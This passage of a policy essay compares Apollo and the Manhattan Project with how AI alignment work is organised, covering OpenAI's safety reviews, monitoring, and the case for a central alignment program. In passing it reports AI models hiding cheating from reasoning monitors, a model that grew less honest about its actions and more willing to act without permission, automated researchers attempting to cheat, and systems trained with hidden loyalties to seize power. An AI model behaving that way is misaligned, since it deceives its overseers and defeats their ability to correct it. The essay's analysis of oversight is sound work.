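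The main difference is that Low made every decision himself, whereas any one of OpenAI's reviewers can stop a run. If each of three reviewers has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious flaw and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. The true figure would be higher, because they read the same documents and may overlook the same things. Reviewers can also stop safe runs by mistake. If each wrongly stops 5 percent of them, and these mistakes are also unrelated, about 14 percent of safe runs will be stopped.

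The reviewers, the training team and the writer of the dissent report all work for OpenAI, so a chief executive who disliked a veto could replace the reviewer or rewrite the guidelines. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is the check on that power. The committee and auditors would have access to the safety cases, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says only that the committee may oversee decisions about safeguards. On Apollo, Low worked for the customer, and the companies that built the spacecraft had to persuade him. OpenAI both builds the models and judges the safety cases, and no outside body can order it to stop a run because of a bad one.

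OpenAI calls the safety case "an aspirational north star" and concedes that its safety cases may not become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialize in safety engineering, find in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the safety cases alignment researchers have proposed fall short of established practice in other industries. Mowshowitz doubted that the procedure would be enough but thought the full version would be far ahead of what companies do today. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage.

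#### The missing baseline

A change board works from a baseline, which an AI model's behavior lacks. Engineers can record the training data, rewards and sandbox settings exactly, and control changes to them much as Low controlled changes to wiring. But they can learn how a training change affected the model only by testing it.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows the difficulty. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission. Presumably nobody at OpenAI had proposed either change, so no reviewer could have refused them in advance. Low assumed that any change might void earlier test results, and that assumption fits a trained model even better than a spacecraft. OpenAI kept the underlying model and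 planned to train it again.

### Parallel approaches

Alignment research pursues several approaches at once. Some researchers train models to change how they behave. Others do interpretability research, trying to infer a model's aims from its internal workings. Evaluators test what models do, and control researchers look for ways to use a model that might be working against them. A small group is trying to build a mathematical theory of AI systems that act for themselves.

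Nobody chose this mixture, and it is uneven. The compiler of the 2025 count put each organization in a single category, and on that basis about 120 people worked on interpretability, 100 on evaluations and only about a dozen on mathematical theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years the best-known group working on theory, ended its technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy. The large companies pay for their own work on training, monitoring and interpretability. The British government pays for much of the work on evaluations. Theory relies mostly on donors, much as thermal diffusion survived on the Navy's money.

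Using several alignment approaches protects against failure only if they do not all depend on the same assumption, and many current approaches do. Monitoring works best when a model writes out its reasoning honestly, including any plan to cheat. OpenAI relies on such monitoring during training and inside the company, and Anthropic relied on it to catch its automated researchers cheating. If future models stop writing down their plans, both companies will lose a safeguard at the same time.

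Researchers also share tests, and nearly all of them study large language models. A method that works only on these models would be of little use if companies switched to another kind of system. A few groups work on other designs. Akshita Singh mentions the startup Conjecture, which has explored systems that have deliberately limited abilities and reason in ways people can follow.

Automated researchers may narrow the field further. The agents in Anthropic's study mostly refined methods that were already popular in published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used a single known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas that agents tried and the scores they reached. This suggests that a narrow range of ideas may not hurt scores on a known test, but it is little evidence about problems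 without a test. A backup matters most for those problems, since the approach that looks best can fail, as the plutonium gun did once the reactor samples arrived.

When Chen and colleagues set two runs to reject proposals that were not novel enough, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas. A research director could therefore get variety from the agents, but would have to ask for it.

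### Whether the pieces fit together

Systems engineering would mean checking how all these methods work together, and OpenAI does some of this internally. It describes layers of protection, including training a model to behave well, containing it in a sandbox and monitoring what it does, so that one layer can catch what another misses. At each stage of development, the company judges whether the combined protections are enough for that model. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox, which tests the whole system.

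The layers can interfere with one another, as rocket stages did. Suppose the training team penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model might stop cheating, or it might only stop mentioning it. The training team's scores would improve either way, but in the second case the monitoring team would lose the evidence it depends on. Each team could meet its own target while the system became less safe. OpenAI says it measures how easy its models are to monitor during training and studies what affects this.

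Correcting one failure can also worsen another. In the main part of Anthropic's study, agents worked on one failure at a time, and the checks for side effects were three tests of general ability. In a further trial, two teams of 12 agents spent a week working on all ten failures together in two larger models, and reduced them jointly. This is evidence that the fixes can coexist, but Anthropic did not test whether they survive the long reinforcement learning that companies apply to their products.

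Outsiders do most of the checking between companies. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems after the company had tightened those systems. OpenAI has since announced that it will let some outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* mentions a prize of $5 million to $20 million from SFF, a philanthropic fund, for ways to help AI companies inspect one another.

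These inspectors resemble Bellcomm more than Boeing after the Apollo fire. They can point out faults but have no authority over the people who would have to fix them. They also examine one company at a time, so nobody looks at problems that arise between companies, such as when one developer's agents interact with another's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It risks the same weakness as ELDO's integration group, which had the right task but no power over the governments that had to cooperate.

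### How the features compare

| Feature of the historical programs | Inside a leading AI company | Across the field | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head with authority over money and priorities | Present | Absent | OpenAI stopped its own training, and nobody could stop a rival's |
| Concentrated talent | Partial | Absent | The largest employer in the 2025 count had 50 people |
| Systems engineering | Partial | Absent | OpenAI judges its own safeguards together, while the companies' joint body is only a plan |
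| Control of design changes | Partial and new | Absent | Senior reviewers at OpenAI can veto a training run, under rules the company can rewrite |
| Several approaches at once | Partial | Partial | Many lines of research, with shared tests and shared assumptions |

Concentrated talent is the hardest entry to judge because the comparison depends on who is counted. The companies look small next to Los Alamos if only people whose main job is alignment count, much larger with the engineers who build and monitor the models, and larger still with agents that do a researcher's work for $4 an hour.

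Two entries in the third column could change soon. The Super Intelligence Force must report by about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, on AI's risks and what role the government should play in overseeing AI. The three companies hope to have their standards body by early 2027. Some people have proposed going much further by putting alignment research under a central program.

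## The case for and against a central alignment program

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI can mean at least three things. Some want a government to bring researchers together to work only on alignment. Others want a single national project to build the most advanced AI, with safety work as part of it. Still others want several countries to build it together in a shared laboratory. An argument for one of these proposals may not support the other two.

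### The three proposals

#### A program for alignment alone

Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) gives the plainest version of the case for a central program. It calls for a "San Francisco Project," as urgent as the Manhattan Project, that would bring together the best researchers to work out how to build safe AI. The essay argues that developers grow AI systems more than they assemble them, and that nobody knows how to guarantee that the result is safe. Such a program would centralize research and leave the companies to build the models.

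The economist Samuel Hammond made a more detailed proposal the same month, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Officials from the Energy Department or the government's standards institute would oversee a joint venture that the leading companies would have to join. The companies would disclose their plans to it in confidence and share their alignment research. The government would build data centers isolated from outside networks, give outside researchers access to large models, and train models for its own use.

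Hammond sorted research into tiers, as biology laboratories do. Companies could freely build on existing models but would have to accept safety tests and audits for somewhat stronger ones. The riskiest training would take place only in the government's sealed data centers.

He also wanted the government to train models "far more powerful than what is currently economical", including some that might be dangerous, so that researchers could see how they behave years before companies could afford to build them. That goes well beyond alignment research. To study the strongest models, a program has to get them from the companies or build them itself, and building them would make it another AI developer.

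#### A single national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what would happen if the American government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. It sets out four priorities and seven safety features for such a project. The first priority is to keep assessing how hard alignment is and whether the project is on track to solve it. *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, which Portside reprinted from Politico, argues for federal ownership of the technology.

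#### An international laboratory

The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments pay for jointly. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes a "CERN for AI" that would merge the leading development efforts into one secure and transparent project. The philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty in *An international project to develop AGI*, which he wrote for the research group Forethought. The group does not currently plan to take the idea further.

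*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a narrower membership, in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, in partnership with companies. An international agency would check each country's regulation, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

Other proposals leave out the United States. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for Europe. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, considers a project run by middle powers and concludes that no single country could manage it. Governments would have to pay, because private investors in those countries have too little money. Leicht accepts that some readers will see his plan as proof that such a project could never work.

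| | Alignment program | National project | International laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | A government agency | The American government | Several governments, under a treaty or partnership |
| Main source of money | One government | One government, perhaps with the companies | Member governments, perhaps with companies |
| What it centralizes | Safety research | Building the strongest models, and safety research | The same, across countries |
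| What stays outside | Building models | Work on weaker models | Work on weaker models, and countries that do not join |

### What governments have started

None of the largest government plans of 2026 matches these proposals. The American government has come closest to the language of the Manhattan Project with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. Officials describe it as comparable to the wartime project in urgency and ambition, according to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). But its purpose is to use AI to speed up other sciences, such as nuclear energy and the search for new materials.

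Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the Energy Department leads the mission and that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it. In July 2026 the department picked 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories lead 87, and companies and nonprofits lead the rest. This arrangement is closer to Bush's wartime research office, which spread contracts among universities and companies, than to Los Alamos.

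The Super Intelligence Force could recommend something more centralized when it reports in early 2027. So far it has told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a CERN for AI in July 2024. The Commission has since created an institute called RAISE to keep that promise, but RAISE links existing centers across Europe instead of gathering people at one site, as Science Business explains in *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE has €107 million in funding, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*, and it also aims to use AI in science.

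The organizers of a separate European initiative want to found a nonprofit laboratory for advanced AI. As of February 2026, they had not settled its funding, location or leadership (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). The early priorities Bertuzzi listed were capabilities, such as controlling machines and acting for a user, and did not include alignment.

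### The case for centralizing

#### Ending the race

Hogarth, who has invested in more than 50 AI companies, including Anthropic, made this argument in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). He wrote that the companies were "running towards a finish line" without oversight or an understanding of what lay beyond it. According to Longreads (2023), he urged them to collaborate and spend more on alignment.

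Having fewer projects also means fewer chances of a disaster. In the Manhattan Project several approaches were safer than one, because a single success was enough. With very capable AI, a single failure might be enough to do irreversible harm. Suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of building a dangerous system, and the projects fail for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one of n projects does so is:

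1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each project independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 10 percent with one project and 41 percent with five. The gap shrinks if the projects share a flaw. If all five use the same training method, and it either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the chance stays at 10 percent. The calculation also assumes that a merged project would be exactly as careful as each separate company. Even so, it is a reason to want few builders of the most capable systems while many groups look for ways to align them.

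An alignment program would not stop the race, since the companies would still compete to build AI. A national project would end it inside one country, though perhaps not completely. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams could still race inside a single project, and that regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies have reason to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

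The effect on the race with China is harder to judge. Pooling American computers might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own efforts. Forethought also expects that a project founded to beat China would be politically difficult to stop. The Manhattan Project supports that worry. Fear of a German bomb drove it, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place that July.

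#### Sharing results

When companies compete, each may keep useful findings to itself, or spend months on a method that a rival has already tried and abandoned. Failed attempts are the bigger loss, because researchers seldom publish them. A central program could collect both the findings and the failures, and Hammond would require the companies to take part.

This argument is sound but supports less centralization than its advocates want. The wartime malaria program shared results through a common catalog while companies and universities kept their own laboratories. Alignment researchers could use a similar catalog of training methods and the failures they caused. Some results would be harder to share, because a detailed account of how a model went wrong may reveal company secrets about how it was trained.

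#### Access to the strongest models

Hammond noted in 2023 that few researchers had unrestricted access to large models, and fewer had enough computing power to test them thoroughly. This is still true of unreleased models. Chatham House suggests that an international laboratory could arrange for researchers to access models from several companies, and so compare the models' safety in a way that no single company can.

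A government program without access to the companies' newest models would be worse off than the companies' own teams. Alignment researchers need to see faults as they appear in new models, and a program that studied last year's models might solve problems the companies no longer had.

Building its own models would be the most expensive option for a central program. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at no more than $200 million, and the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in 2023 money, enough for at least 120 such training runs. But the Centre for Future Generations reports that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on computing infrastructure in 2025, more than three times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Making companies grant access to their models would be much cheaper and would not add another competitor to the race.

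#### Somebody who can stop the work

Today each company can halt only its own training. The head of a single project could halt all training, much as George Low's decisions bound every company that worked on the Apollo spacecraft.

Stopping the work and running it are separate powers, however. An aviation regulator can ground an airliner it did not design. The person who runs a project is under the most pressure to meet its deadline, so the power to stop it may be safer with somebody else. The need for someone who can stop the work is therefore a strong argument for a regulator, but a weaker one for a national project.

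### The case against

#### Nothing to manage toward

A director of alignment would have no agreed description of an aligned system, so the staff would probably work toward whatever they could measure. They might report steadily improving test scores while making no progress on the harder problem of alignment.

Advocates can answer that Roosevelt paid for fission research before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible. An alignment program could likewise begin by finding out what to measure, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* makes that kind of assessment its first priority. But measurements could settle arguments about the bomb, as they did for the plutonium gun, and nobody yet has one that would settle arguments about highly capable AI as cleanly.

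#### Choosing a theory too soon

A central program has a single budget, and its head may favor the ideas that look best at the time. Researchers then move to the work that is funded. In the Manhattan Project, leaders favored other methods of enriching uranium over thermal diffusion, and work on it continued only because the Navy paid for it.

A central program could fund rival approaches, as Groves did on a huge scale, but Groves could compare his plants by what they produced. In alignment, supporters of one approach often doubt that another addresses the real problem. A program head would have to either settle that argument with little evidence or fund work that most of the staff thought pointless.

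#### Concentrated power

Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would put too much power in one place. Forethought stresses that it is uncertain, and thinks anyone very confident that merging would be good should be less confident.

The worry about a single project concerns systems far stronger than today's. Companies that compete have to sell access to their models, which spreads the benefits, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, so someone could more easily train a system with a hidden loyalty and use it to seize power. The project would also be closer to the government, which would remove a check on both the project and the government.

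The best reply is to design the project with limits. Many companies could adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought considers these limits weaker than competition, because a government can repeal a rule, while a company that stops serving its customers loses them. In the Manhattan Project, because of secrecy, hardly anyone below Groves knew enough to argue with him about the project as a whole, and even his superiors learned only what he told them.

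This objection is much weaker against a program that does only alignment research, because such a program would not control any powerful systems. The objection would fully apply to Hammond's version once the government's own models became the strongest.

#### Faster progress toward dangerous systems

If three companies with equal numbers of computers merged, the new project could train a model with three times the computing power that any of them had. A national project might therefore reach dangerous abilities sooner. Or it might be slower, because it would be more bureaucratic and would lose the ideas that rival companies come up with. Forethought does not think anyone can say which effect would be larger.

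An alignment program raises a milder version of the problem. Companies want models that follow instructions reliably, so successful alignment research makes their products more useful and may bring in more money to build stronger models. The research should still continue, because users would be worse off with capable systems that ignore instructions, but this side effect is a reason to spend more of the public money on work with little commercial value, such as detecting whether a model is hiding something.

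#### Too few judges

A large alignment program would need senior researchers to decide which proposals to fund. An unofficial count from 2025 found about 620 people working in technical AI safety, many of them junior. The program would have to take its senior staff from the companies and government institutes, where they now check the strongest models. The physicists Oppenheimer recruited, by contrast, could usually leave behind work that mattered less than the bomb.

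Hammond proposed that the existing alignment groups help set the program's priorities, or even run it. This would keep their expertise, but a small circle of people who know one another would be judging their own plans. Bush's office had less of this problem in wartime medicine because it could draw on a whole profession to fill more than thirty committees. A new alignment program could recruit reviewers from related fields such as computer security and statistics, who could assess whether an experiment was sound, though probably not whether it was the right one to do.

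### Is alignment short of ideas or of organization?

Many of these disagreements depend on what kind of problem alignment is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known proponent of the view that the field lacks ideas. He has argued for years that nobody has a workable plan, and that paying brilliant people from other fields would not produce one, because neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. If he is right, a central program would mostly fund more research that does not address the problem.

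Hammond replied that if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky's followers believe, then either humanity is lost anyway or the project will produce solid grounds for shutting AI development down. This assumes that the project would discover the danger before it built something it could not contain, and that the government would act on the discovery after spending billions of dollars.

People who expect the worst often prefer a ban to any kind of program. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti wants governments to impose a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which he defines as swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. He thinks slowing down would not remove the threat. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill along these lines in September 2026. Such a ban would rule out a national project or an international laboratory that aimed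 at superintelligence, but it would allow an alignment program. In 2023, Hammond dismissed a worldwide crackdown as implausible, so he thought governments should speed up safety research instead.

Other researchers increasingly see alignment as engineering, and can point to Anthropic's automated researchers, which succeeded with variations of familiar methods. If these researchers are right, more computers and better coordination would help a great deal, and a central program could supply both.

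The weakness of this view is that the successes come from problems that already had tests. As Singh points out, testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that every serious problem is gone. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 3 in 1,000, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing so:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean result therefore makes a failure rate above 0.3 percent unlikely, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. A model given a million similar tasks a day could still fail at 3,000 of them. The calculation also covers only situations like those in the tests, and the greatest worry about very capable systems is that they will behave differently when the situation changes.

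### Sorting the tasks

Yudkowsky and the engineers could each be right about a different part of alignment work. Some tasks have a product that testers can try to break, while others still lack an agreed way to recognize success, so the two kinds need to be managed differently.

| Task | Can testers check the result? | Management that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing off the computers where models train | Yes, by trying to break out | Systems engineering and strict control of changes |
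| Monitoring models for cheating | Yes, for kinds of cheating that testers can stage | One person responsible, with targets and outside attackers |
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Mostly, though a model may hide what it can do | Common standards and independent testers |
| Deciding whether to release a model | Yes, against limits agreed in advance | A named person or board with the power to refuse |
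| Correcting known failures, such as sycophancy | Yes on the test, less surely outside it | Several approaches with shared scores |
| Finding out what a model knows but does not reveal | Only through human judges, who may be wrong | Several groups, with access to strong models |
| Inferring a model's aims from its internal workings | In part | The same |
| Showing that a system more capable than its overseers is aligned | No | Patient funding for rival ideas, with no fixed plan |

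Ordinary management can go a long way in monitoring AI agents. In Anthropic's study, 39 of about 1,600 records of agents' work contained attempts to cheat. A monitor that caught 90 percent of cheating and wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest work would catch about 35 of those 39 and raise about 31 false alarms, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong. A manager can set targets for both kinds of error, assign one team to meet them and ask another to try to defeat the monitor. Engineers should also retest it after any change to the model it monitors.

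A schedule or a change board would mostly slow down work on the tasks at the bottom of the table. These tasks resemble the implosion work at Los Alamos in 1943, when a small group was still learning which questions to ask. A program head can choose the question, fund several attempts and make sure researchers have models to study, but does not yet have a sound basis for choosing the method.

The two kinds of work depend on each other. Many monitors require models to keep writing their plans down, and whether models will do so is a research question. A program that funded only the testable tasks could therefore build a very good monitor and later find that it relied on a false assumption, as the designers of the plutonium gun did with their weapon. Somebody should keep a list of these assumptions and recheck them with each new model.

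### Middle forms

Several arrangements would supply some of what a central program promises without putting everything under one head.

#### A shared funder of rival approaches

A government or a group of donors could pay for competing lines of research and leave the methods to the researchers, as Bush's office did. Hammond suggested prize competitions and small organizations, each set up to solve one problem. Britain's £15 million Alignment Project is an early and modest example. Such a funder can keep supporting an unfashionable idea, which matters most for tasks that nobody can yet test. It needs fewer judges than a program that also has to manage laboratories, because it can give small grants to several approaches and wait for results.

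Funding researchers would not by itself give them access to the companies' unreleased models. A funder might solve part of this problem by requiring companies that contribute to provide access. The field also needs more than one funder, so that researchers can take a proposal rejected by one office to another.

#### Common standards

Standards suit the testable tasks, and this is where governments and companies have moved fastest. Under the White House accord, the companies accepted internal risk reviews, outside audits and supervision by their boards, as described in IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). On 3 December they agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

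| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce how they will monitor their models' alignment and keep them out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These promises have firm dates but are voluntary, and each company sets its own internal standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards for all of them.

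In an open letter in October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that are good at hacking and to keep a registry of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They also wanted developers to keep new frontier models off outside networks at first, and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A few days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

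A standards body can work without doing research, and it can require a sealed computer system without first settling what alignment is. But it needs power over its members, which Europe's rocket organization lacked.

#### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see models before release and watch how the company trains them. In 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, proposed placing evaluators inside companies, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft who signed in a personal capacity. They were concerned that AI might soon do most AI research and compress years of progress into months. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek account of their paper, reports that they asked governments to gain a clear view of this automation, develop ways to control a sudden acceleration,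 and draw up emergency plans before one begins.

To let governments see what is happening, the researchers proposed that companies admit auditors and report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and where they rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions. To give governments some control, the researchers also proposed safety requirements, limits on how fast models' abilities may grow, and monitoring of risky experiments, with the power to halt them.

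The evaluators' independence depends on who employs them. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for the Defense Department to appoint research centers that already work for the American government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess companies' evaluations. The standards institute would publish the qualifications the centers need. These centers have experience in computer security and no AI models to sell, just as Ramo-Wooldridge had no missiles to sell.

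Apollo had a closer parallel in the resident managers at its contractors' plants. The companies accepted them because NASA was paying. AI companies sell to the public, so an evaluator's authority would have to come from a law or from a contract that the company could not easily cancel. Without that authority, an evaluator who found a dangerous flaw during a training run could warn the company but could not make it stop.
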